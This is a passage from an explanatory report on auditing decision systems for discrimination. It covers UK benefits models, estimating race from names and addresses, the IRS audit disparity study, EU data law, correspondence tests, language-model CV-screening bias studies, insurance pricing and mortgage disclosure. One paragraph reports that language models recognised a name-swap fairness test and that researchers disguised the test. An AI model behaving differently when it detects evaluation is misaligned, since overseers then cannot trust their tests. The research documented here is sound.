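The main limit is lack of access to the program and its results. The UK department can run its model on last year's requests, but a claimant cannot. Trendall reports that the department withheld the contents of 17 fields in the register entry because, it said, the details could help fraudsters.

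Members of Parliament have had little more success than claimants. In October 2026 one of them asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates. The answer could be accurate and still leave out the advances model, because an employee's review of an advance may not count as a fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose which existing claims to review.

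### What data an auditor needs

To carry out all the analyses above, an auditor needs:

- a record of every case the system considered, including those it did not flag
- the score, the final decision and the version of the system
- the job, office or product involved, so that pooling does not mislead
- the result of any later check, and who decided it
- a random sample of cases that somebody checked regardless of the score
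- each person's age, sex, race and other relevant characteristics

Organisations are often reluctant to share individual records because of privacy, and the usual ways of protecting privacy can make audits less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, which predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor received summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the errors, even though the auditor was only comparing groups. Small groups are especially vulnerable to these errors. Artificial records that imitate real ones also protect privacy, but they may leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

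Accurate totals from the organisation can therefore be more useful than a small or altered set of records. But an auditor who uses totals has to trust the organisation's definitions, and could not tell from the UK department's totals how many refusals were mistaken.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that in an American disparate-impact case, an applicant can win even after the employer has justified its practice, by proving that the employer could have used a less discriminatory method that worked about as well. If the employer used a large machine-learning model, the applicant might have to build a rival model without the employer's data or computers.

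Cen and colleagues propose a way to do this that takes less computation. An expert trains as few as seven small models, measures how accuracy trades off against equal selection rates, and uses a formula to estimate the trade-off for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's selection rates are much less equal than its model's accuracy requires, an equally accurate model with more equal rates probably exists. The method worked in simulations with artificial data. The expert still needs test data, a small part of the training data, and the sizes of the model and its training set. Only the employer or its supplier can provide most of these.

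Many lenders and agencies do not know the race of the people they assess, so even an auditor with full access to their records may have to estimate it from names and addresses.

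## Measuring disparities when group data are missing

An American car lender can't count its refusals by race, because credit law generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages. The US tax agency does not ask taxpayers about race either. The UK benefits department asks claimants, but it set the answers aside because fewer than 70% of the people concerned had responded. To compare groups in records like these, an analyst has to estimate who belongs to which group or get the information from another source.

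### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial make-up of a surname with the places where people of each race live. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One of them lives in a district that is home to 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. The probability that she is Black is

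(0.30 × 0.0004) ÷ (0.30 × 0.0004 + 0.70 × 0.0001) = 0.00012 ÷ 0.00019 ≈ 63%.

The numerator is the share of people with her surname who are Black, multiplied by the share of all Black people who live in her district. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, here only two. Going by the surname alone, the odds that she is Black are 3 to 7. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in this district, so the odds become 12 to 7. Newer versions also use first names. If hers is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds rise to 24 to 7, a probability of 77%.

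The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The method also needs tables of names by race, which the US census publishes and few other countries have. The method can't be used to measure disparities by disability, because a name and address give almost no indication of whether someone is disabled.

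### How an estimate can distort a gap

Treating everyone with a probability above 50% as Black will put some people in the wrong group, and these errors can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the real one.

Errors in classifying people by group shrink the measured disparity when they are unrelated to the decisions. If an agency checks 30 of 1,000 Black claimants and 10 of 1,000 white claimants, the gap is 2 percentage points. If 200 people chosen at random from each group are misclassified as members of the other, the measured rates become, on average, 2.6% and 1.4%, a gap of 1.2 points.

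Errors in inferring race can inflate the measured gap when they are related to the decisions. For example, an agency might check 5% of claimants in a poor, mostly Black district and 1% in mixed areas. If 500 Black claimants live in the poor district, and another 500 live in the mixed areas along with 9,000 white claimants, the true rates are 3% for Black claimants and 1% for white claimants. A method that identifies only the people in the poor district as Black would give rates of 5% and 1%, which doubles the gap.

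*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by making two estimates that err in opposite directions. In a small example, an agency operates in two districts of 4,000 people each. In Eastside, 3,000 residents are Black, and the agency checks 5% of them and 3% of the other residents. In Westside, 1,000 residents are Black, and it checks 4% of them and 2% of the others. The analyst knows only the racial make-up of each district and the number of checks, 180 in Eastside and 100 in Westside.

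| | Black residents checked | Others checked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.75% | 2.25% | 2.5 points |
| Weighted estimate | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| Straight-line estimate | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.0 points |

The weighted estimate divides each district's checks by race in proportion to its population, so it attributes 135 of Eastside's 180 checks and 25 of Westside's 100 to Black residents. Both counts are too low because the agency checked Black residents more often than other residents in each district.

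The overall rate rises from 2.5% to 4.5% as the Black share of a district rises from 25% to 75%. The straight-line estimate extends this trend to Black shares of 0% and 100%, which gives rates of 1.5% and 5.5%. This gap is too wide because the estimate attributes the whole difference between the districts to race, although the agency checked people of every race more often in Eastside.

The true disparity must lie between the two estimates if Black people face more checks than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more checks. If only one of these patterns holds, both estimates can be too high or both too low. Researchers can test for the patterns only in a sample of people whose race they know.

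These assumptions make the range narrow enough to be useful. Elzayn and colleagues report that an earlier method, which allows for every pattern consistent with the data, could not even establish which group faced more tax audits.

### The US tax-audit study

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, keeps tax returns and its methods of choosing which to audit confidential, so outsiders had long been unable to test those methods for racial disparities. According to Stanford HAI (2023), this changed after President Biden ordered federal agencies in January 2021 to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with Stanford researchers on anonymised records of about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

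The researchers took first names by race from mortgage applications, surnames by race from the census, and the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, from a census survey. They had all three for 73% of returns and used whichever were available for the rest. The method gave 77% of taxpayers a probability of 10% or less of being Black and 4.4% a probability of 90% or more. Nearly a fifth fell in between.

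To test their assumptions, the researchers used voter registration records from North Carolina, where voters can state their race. Treasury economists matched names and addresses behind a firewall, found about 2.5 million matches (a match rate of 47%), and gave the other researchers anonymised results. Both patterns held in this sample, and records from six other states gave similar results.

The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

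Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Fortune (2024) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits. The gap exceeded 4 percentage points among unmarried men who claimed dependents. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, it was between 0.10 and 0.18 points.

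People had suspected that Black taxpayers faced more audits because more of them claimed the credit. In the study's main breakdown, their higher claim rate accounted for only about a fifth of the gap, while the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants accounted for at least 70%.

The IRS conducts about 94% of audits of claimants by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit ends. A claimant who gets an audit letter knows that the IRS has picked her return, but she cannot know that it picks Black claimants about three times as often as others.

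### Why a system that ignored race produced the gap

Software called the Dependent Database, which did not use race, selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants. To find out whether unpaid tax explained the gap, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had carried out on randomly chosen returns between 2010 and 2014. These showed how much people owed, whether or not the software would have picked them. Among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

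The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants, about 1.45% of the total. The table gives the weighted estimates.

| Returns chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayments of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
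| Largest actual underpayments of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The number of Black claimants selected depends mostly on what the system is designed to find. It selects more when it looks for people who claimed too much credit and fewer when it looks for the most unpaid tax. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who did not qualify (27%, compared with 16% of others). The researchers think one reason is the lower marriage rate among Black Americans, combined with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. A false claim for a child can cost the government no more than the value of the credits, but the tax lost to hidden income has no such limit.

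The choice of target explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.1 points, but the actual gap was almost 2. Some of the rest may come from the data, since the birth records the IRS uses to verify claims more often lack the father's identity when the taxpayer is Black.

The IRS keeps its model secret, so the researchers reconstructed its effect using their own model, which had the same aim and produced a similar gap.

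The IRS can argue that wrongly claimed credits are a real problem and that auditing them is cheap. The improper payment rate on refundable credits was 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Auditing a claimant's return costs about $370 if it has substantial business income and $23 otherwise, so pursuing the largest underpayments would probably mean fewer audits. But the study found that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, and Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors. These points matter for the legal idea of justification because the IRS had another method that fell less heavily on Black taxpayers and found more unpaid tax.

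### What the tax agency did

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers "may be audited at higher rates" than their share of the population would suggest, though any estimate was very uncertain. He added that the agency would never use estimated race to choose whom to audit. In September, Werfel promised in his *Prepared Remarks* (2023) far fewer postal audits of people claiming credits, an updated risk score, trials of two new selection methods, and more action against dishonest tax preparers.

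The IRS kept its promise to cut audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the division responsible for most of these audits started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 the next year. The division moved the staff to other audits, so its total number of audits hardly changed. But the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity in audits.

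Without a goal, it is hard to say what the cut achieved. Fewer audits of claimants should narrow the overall gap, because the disparity is greatest among them. But halving every claimant's chance of an audit would still have left Black claimants 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited. Only the new scoring and selection methods can change that ratio, and TIGTA's report has no results for them.

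*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the IRS counted an audit as successful if the taxpayer did not reply to its letter, just as if it had confirmed an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS plans future audits from past results, it may keep choosing the kinds of people who do not reply. GAO also found that some of the risk scores differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO's online record, with updates up to January 2025, lists them all as open.

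According to the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), which advised the Treasury, reports of improper payments had earlier led the watchdogs TIGTA and GAO, as well as Congress, to press for more audits of people claiming the credit.

Staff losses have since reduced auditing in general. New audits of individuals fell by 30% in fiscal year 2025, according to CFO Brew. Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported in September that audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), found that excluding audits related to the credit largely eliminated the high audit rate among people with the lowest incomes.

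### Europe's limits on sensitive data

A European tax agency that wanted to repeat this study would also face a legal obstacle. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't cover age or sex, so an employer can compare men's and women's interview rates much more easily than those of ethnic groups or disabled people.

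A bank may not discriminate by ethnic origin, even unintentionally, but it has no easy way to find out whether it does. It could ask applicants for consent to collect their ethnicity, but the GDPR requires consent to be free, and someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. Data protection law also requires organisations to collect only the data they need, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, and a bank can assess a loan without knowing the applicant's ethnicity. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid these restrictions, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a protected trait indirectly. National laws can create further exceptions. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, allows organisations to use ethnicity data to monitor equality.

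In its original form, the EU's AI Act added an exception that let developers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data if this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, such as artificial records, would not work. Developers had to secure the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The exception covered only developers, so it did not help a bank or employer that had bought its software. It allowed testing but did not require it, and developers still had to get the data from somebody.

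In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to both laws. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission wanted to extend the exception for bias testing to organisations that use AI and to systems that are not high-risk. Parliament approved a revised set of amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of member states gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

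The GDPR changes are not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Much of the argument is about using personal data to train AI, and the privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the position creates "massive loopholes".

### Asking people, linking records and using a go-between

The simplest alternative to estimating a trait is to ask people about it in a voluntary survey. A survey is the most practical way to learn about disability, and it lets people describe themselves rather than be classified by a formula. But those who answer may differ from those who do not.

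Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 minority applicants and 100 of 1,000 majority applicants, then asks everyone about their ethnicity. Of the people it approved, 80% answer, compared with 60% of the refused majority applicants and only 30% of the refused minority applicants, perhaps because they trust the lender least. The survey will show refusal rates of 8.6% for minority applicants and 7.7% for majority applicants, when the true rates are 20% and 10%. Altogether 74% of people answered, so the survey would meet even the UK department's 70% threshold despite this error. Asking before the decision would help, but applicants might then worry that their answers would count against them.

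An organisation can also send its records to the national statistics office, which links them to its own data on people and returns only totals for each group. Nobody has to answer new questions, and the organisation never learns any individual's ethnicity. But the office can supply only the categories it holds. If it records where people and their parents were born, the totals will not show discrimination against a minority whose families have lived in the country for generations. Some records will not match, and the people left out may be those who move often or whose names officials spell in several ways. The law may also prevent linking. American researchers have linked tax records to census answers on race for other purposes, but legal and institutional constraints kept Elzayn and colleagues from doing the same.

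A trusted intermediary is an independent body that holds the sensitive data, compares the groups and reports only the result. The Treasury economists who matched the North Carolina voters played a similar role in the tax study. An intermediary could serve many small employers that each have too few applicants to test alone. It still has to get the data by one of the other methods, so its results are subject to the same errors. Somebody also has to pay for it, and outsiders may doubt the result if the company being tested does. In Europe, the AI Act's original exception would have been a poor basis for this arrangement because it barred developers from passing the sensitive data to anyone else.

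All of these methods require the analyst to decide in advance which groups to compare. When no group data are available, a program can instead search for clusters of people with unusually bad results, as researchers did with the Dutch student-grant checks. People then have to work out what the members of a cluster have in common.

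## Tests with invented applicants and customers

Researchers who invent the applicants know which group each one belongs to. In a correspondence test, they send an organisation matched applications that differ in one trait, such as a name that suggests a particular race, and compare the responses. One pair was enough to expose iTutorGroup's age rule, but most differences in treatment are much smaller, and detecting them can take tens of thousands of applications.

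### 83,000 applications to large US employers

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, published in 2022, describe a test of 108 companies. It worked like this:

1. They picked entry-level jobs on the companies' own hiring websites, up to 125 per company and each in a different county, so that no single manager could decide a company's result.
2. They gave each invented applicant a school near the job, two or three relevant past jobs, and a phone number and email address that they monitored.
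3. They signalled race through names. A name qualified if more than 90% of the people who have it are of one race. They used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so that no single name could sway the result.
4. Chance decided which application in each pair got the Black name and which got the white one. It also decided age, education and work history, so the two groups were equally qualified on average.
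5. They sent four pairs to each job, a day or two apart to avoid suspicion.
6. They counted the applicants whom the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the invented applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, so an employer with these rates would pass the four-fifths rule. But the names were the only systematic difference between the two groups, and chance is not a plausible explanation with more than 83,000 applications. No real applicant could have noticed the gap, because a Black name reduced contacts by about 21 per 1,000 applications.

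Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should misidentify about one of them at most. Men and women did equally well overall only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

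This kind of test covers whatever handles an application, whether software, a recruiter or both. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website. They therefore doubt that screening algorithms explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

### Asking language models to judge CVs

Researchers can also leave out the employer and test software directly. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can score a CV when asked. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the experience, education and skills at random from real-world patterns, added names that suggested sex and race, and had the model GPT-3.5 score each CV from 0 to 100.

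Compared with otherwise similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These small gaps can change the result for applicants who score near a pass mark. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the applicants would pass. Black men would pass 1.4 percentage points less often than white men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more often.

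A comparison by race alone would almost have missed the lower scores for Black men. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's lead over white women offset about half of Black men's deficit. The researchers published an extended version covering five models in 2025. According to their summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

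Other studies have asked different models different questions. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) tested models that rank CVs for a job. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used about 6,000 real job adverts. It gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary, among other things. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models, most of them newer than those in the other tests.

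| Test | What the models produced | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, extended version | Score out of 100 | Women in all five models, and white men over Black men in most |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranking of CVs | White names 85% of the time, female names only 11% |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | White and male names in the one model from 2023. In later models, Black names or neither race, and female names or neither sex |
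| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Men in all five models, by 1.0% to 2.8%, with less consistent differences by race |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | Nobody, after a correction for making 36 comparisons |

### Why the results conflict

Even tests of the same model can give different results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' test, but Gao and colleagues found that it invited men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. The two teams used different CVs and instructions, and An's team asked for a score while Gao's asked for a yes or no. Both results could be correct for the set-ups used, but neither shows what the model would do with a particular employer's instructions and applicants.

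Gao and colleagues think the main cause is the age of the model. In their test, the 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, about as much as the human employers in the field experiment. No later model significantly favoured white names, and one favoured Black names by 3.0 points. They suspect that developers trained the later models to avoid bias and sometimes overcorrected. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar explanation for models that slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. But in An and colleagues' extended test, some models from 2024 scored Black men lower. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model for men and women combined, so their averages could hide a penalty for Black men.

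Some tests change more than one trait at once. Keita and colleagues described the women in their CVs with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive", because people often describe men and women this way. They also ran a smaller test of 300 CVs that used the same words for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when told to act as a senior expert. So part of the gap between men's and women's estimates came from the wording. That part matters if real applicants describe themselves in these ways, but it is not a response to the applicant's sex alone.

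Vohra and Ravikiran caught a similar problem in their own work. In one side test, Black applicants seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the Black names were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

The models may also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that were identical except for the name, and the models ranked all four as equal every time. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. This doesn't prove that the models ranked the applications equally because they recognised a test, since the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But real applicants are never identical, so such an obvious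 test reveals little about how a model ranks them.

To disguise the test, the researchers spread the names across applications of different quality. The models then mentioned bias in only 2% of their answers and still showed no significant racial gap. The researchers could rule out a penalty as large as the one that had prompted their study in hiring, but the test was too imprecise to rule it out in lending and emergency care. The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names, with applicants listed first gaining about a tenth of a place.

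Vohra and Ravikiran's test is the best evidence on recent models, and it suggests that names alone are unlikely to trigger a large bias in the five they tested. It provides little information about older models, which employers may still be using in products they bought years ago.

### Car insurance quotes by postcode

The driver with the €900 quote had nothing to compare it with. A mystery shopper, who poses as a customer, can get a second quote from an insurer's website for someone who differs from the driver in only one respect.

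In March 2022 Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives free advice, reported on car insurance after a year-long investigation. It first looked at the records of some 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt in 2021, which listed what they paid for car insurance. People of colour paid £250 a year more on average than white people, and differences in age, sex and income did not account for this. But the records did not include how often people had made claims or what cars they drove, so the charity could not tell from them whether insurers had a good reason for the difference.

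The charity then commissioned a mystery-shopping exercise, with 649 attempts to get a quote for six invented customers at eight postcodes. Most of the customers' details, including their car, job and claims history, stayed the same. Changing the name made no statistically significant difference to the quotes, but changing the postcode did. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in places where more than half the residents were people of colour than in the area with the fewest. People of every ethnicity in those places face the higher price, but the charity estimates that 26% of people of colour in England live in areas like these, compared with 2% of white people.

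The test found that insurers price by postcode, which may work as a proxy for ethnicity, but not that they treat customers differently because of their ethnicity. Citizens Advice concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain the higher prices. Eight postcodes are too few to rule out other differences between the places.

The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. That does not contradict Citizens Advice, which had found that prices differed by postcode. People from the industry and its regulators suggested other causes to the charity, such as more cars parked on the street or the distance to a garage. Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023) objected in *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*,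 a follow-up paper from Citizens Advice, that nobody had tested these explanations statistically. They argued that British equality law requires insurers to justify the difference with evidence.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, had data on 6.1 million motor policies, which Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They did not know the customers' ethnicity, so they used the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Premiums were much higher in areas with more people from ethnic minorities, but so were the insurers' forecasts of what each policy would cost them in claims. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to an ethnic minority, the average premium was £627. The gap was almost £300 before the researchers accounted for risk and £28 afterwards.

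The comparison depends on the insurers' own forecasts. If an insurer's model overestimated the risk in some neighbourhoods, its premiums there would look justified. The researchers therefore also looked at what insurers had paid out, and these costs broadly rose with the forecasts, which makes a large overcharge unlikely. They could not repeat their main analysis with the actual costs, because the figure was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and they did not have the insurers' full pricing algorithms.

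The FCA's interim director of insurance wrote in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* (Reynolds) that the regulator does not know what causes the remaining £28, and probably cannot know. One possibility he mentions is that insurers charge more for motoring convictions, which their forecasts may leave out.

Citizens Advice has accepted that risk explains most of the difference. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee in which the charity welcomed the research but was "disappointed that no action followed" to help people who face higher costs. Its mystery shoppers had found a pattern that no single customer could see, and the regulator needed the insurers' records to find out how much of it was justified.

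### What a matched test can miss

Researchers can run a correspondence test without a complaint, the organisation's permission or an estimate of anyone's race. If they randomise properly, the test also shows that the trait they changed caused the difference in decisions, which statistics on real decisions can rarely show.

Tests with matched pairs can miss rules that harm one group more than another. A lender might refuse everyone without 24 months of income records, a rule that excludes far more women than men. It will refuse both a man and a woman with 19 months of records, and approve both if they have 30. The lender passes every such test because the two applicants always have equal records. Citizens Advice avoided this problem by varying the suspected proxy itself and then using census data to count who lives in the expensive areas.

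A test of a general language model also leaves out the settings that an employer may add, such as its own instructions, a pass mark or a way of combining the model's output with other scores. None of the CV tests above examined Workday's Candidate Skills Match, the feature in dispute in Derek Mobley's lawsuit, so they cannot show whether it treated him unfairly. Testers who apply through an employer's website do test the real settings, but they see only the final decision and cannot tell whether software or a person made it.

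Invented people rarely get far into the process. They cannot attend an interview, for example. Kline and colleagues made sure that their applicants passed any personality test an employer required, so they could not have found bias in those tests. Decisions made after the software has finished can matter a good deal. The University of Washington describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems. Their choices showed little bias when they had no recommendations, but mirrored the bias in the recommendations when those were biased.

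The method works best where an organisation will answer a stranger. Lenders usually check an applicant's credit file, which an invented person does not have, and a false claim for benefits can be a crime. This helps explain why the best evidence on benefits comes from agencies' own records. Organisations can also block testers. Kline and colleagues had to drop some companies from later rounds because of new technical barriers on their hiring websites.

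### The legal position of testers

In the United States, a person can sue in federal court only if she has standing, which generally means that the defendant has injured her. A tester does not want the flat or the job, but the Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) that a housing tester can still have standing. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, said Havens Realty had falsely told her that it had no flats available. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself would injure her even if she never meant to rent.

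Kim and Eisler want courts to extend this reasoning to testers who send invented profiles to screening software, but this could be difficult. The Supreme Court has since tightened its requirement of a concrete injury, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), and courts had still not settled whether testing organisations have standing in employment cases when Kline and colleagues published their study. A tester whose invented applicant receives a low score has not necessarily been lied to, so Coleman's argument may not apply.

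The EEOC can act without a complaint from an injured applicant, and its commissioners brought an average of 13 charges of their own a year between 2016 and 2019. President Trump's order to stop using disparate impact need not prevent the agency from using correspondence tests, because a gap in how an employer treats equally qualified applicants with different names suggests that it responded to race itself. Kline and colleagues doubt that such statistics alone would win a case, but think they could help investigators decide where to look.

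Testers also risk being sued or prosecuted. Many websites' terms of service ban false profiles, and researchers who planned to create some to study discrimination feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under that law. The Supreme Court's decision a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* supports that reading, because it limited part of the law to people who obtain information that is off limits to them. Neither ruling stops a website from deleting a tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

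## Published audits, public registers and inspections

A tester sees only what an organisation will show a stranger. Lawmakers can bring more to light by requiring organisations to give the public or a regulator evidence about all their decisions. How much this reveals depends on what organisations must report and who decides whether the duty applies. American mortgage lending has the longest record of such reporting.

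### Every mortgage application in a public file

The US Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975, when people suspected banks of refusing to lend in certain city neighbourhoods. At first, lenders reported only totals for each area. A 1989 amendment made them report individual applications, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. If an in-person applicant declines to state their race, the lender must record it based on their appearance or surname. Regulators publish most of the data every year and name each lender.

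The file includes both approved and refused applicants, whether or not they suspected anything was wrong. It also records their race, which car lenders are not allowed to ask about.

In 2021 The Markup analysed more than two million applications from the 2019 file, all for conventional home loans, which have no government insurance. Its reporters estimated how much race affected the chance of refusal after accounting for 17 other factors, including income and debts. Lenders were 40% more likely to refuse Latino applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 70% for Native Americans and 80% for Black applicants. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* points out that the lenders used proprietary software, so applicants could not see how it worked.

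### The missing credit scores

The lenders' trade associations objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The Markup could not include them because the government, which collects the scores from lenders, keeps them out of the public file. Someone could otherwise match the file with property records and identify borrowers.

The objection is serious, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same incomes and debts, but more people in group B have low credit scores. In both groups, a lender refuses 4% of people with high scores and 44% of people with low ones.

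| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 100 | 250 |
| Refused despite a high score | 36 | 30 |
| Refused with a low score | 44 | 110 |
| All refusals | 80 (8%) | 140 (14%) |

An analyst without the scores would find that the lender is 75% more likely to refuse a similar applicant from group B, although it treats people with the same score alike.

Lenders objected that the first detailed figures on mortgage refusals left out relevant facts, so the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for them. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues reported that accounting for these facts reduced the gap in refusal rates between minority and white applicants from 18 percentage points to about 8.

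More recent evidence is more favorable to lenders. The Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used the confidential file, which includes credit scores, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* They found that credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. They attributed at least part of this remaining gap to risks that even their data did not record. The file also contained recommendations from automated underwriting systems, which assess loans without being given the applicant's race. These systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants.

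So The Markup's percentages probably overstate how differently lenders treat people with the same finances. The economists' result leaves open whether lenders should rely so heavily on credit scores, which are lower on average among Black and Hispanic Americans. A claimant could still argue that another measure would predict repayment as well and exclude fewer people. Outsiders could tell from the public file where to look, and regulators already held the data they needed to look further.

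### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to notify candidates about automated hiring tools, also requires them to disclose information to the public, but much less than the mortgage file contains. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an independent auditor must examine each covered tool for bias every year, and the employer must post the results on its website.

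The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. Each ratio compares a group with the most successful group. If the tool produces a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample.

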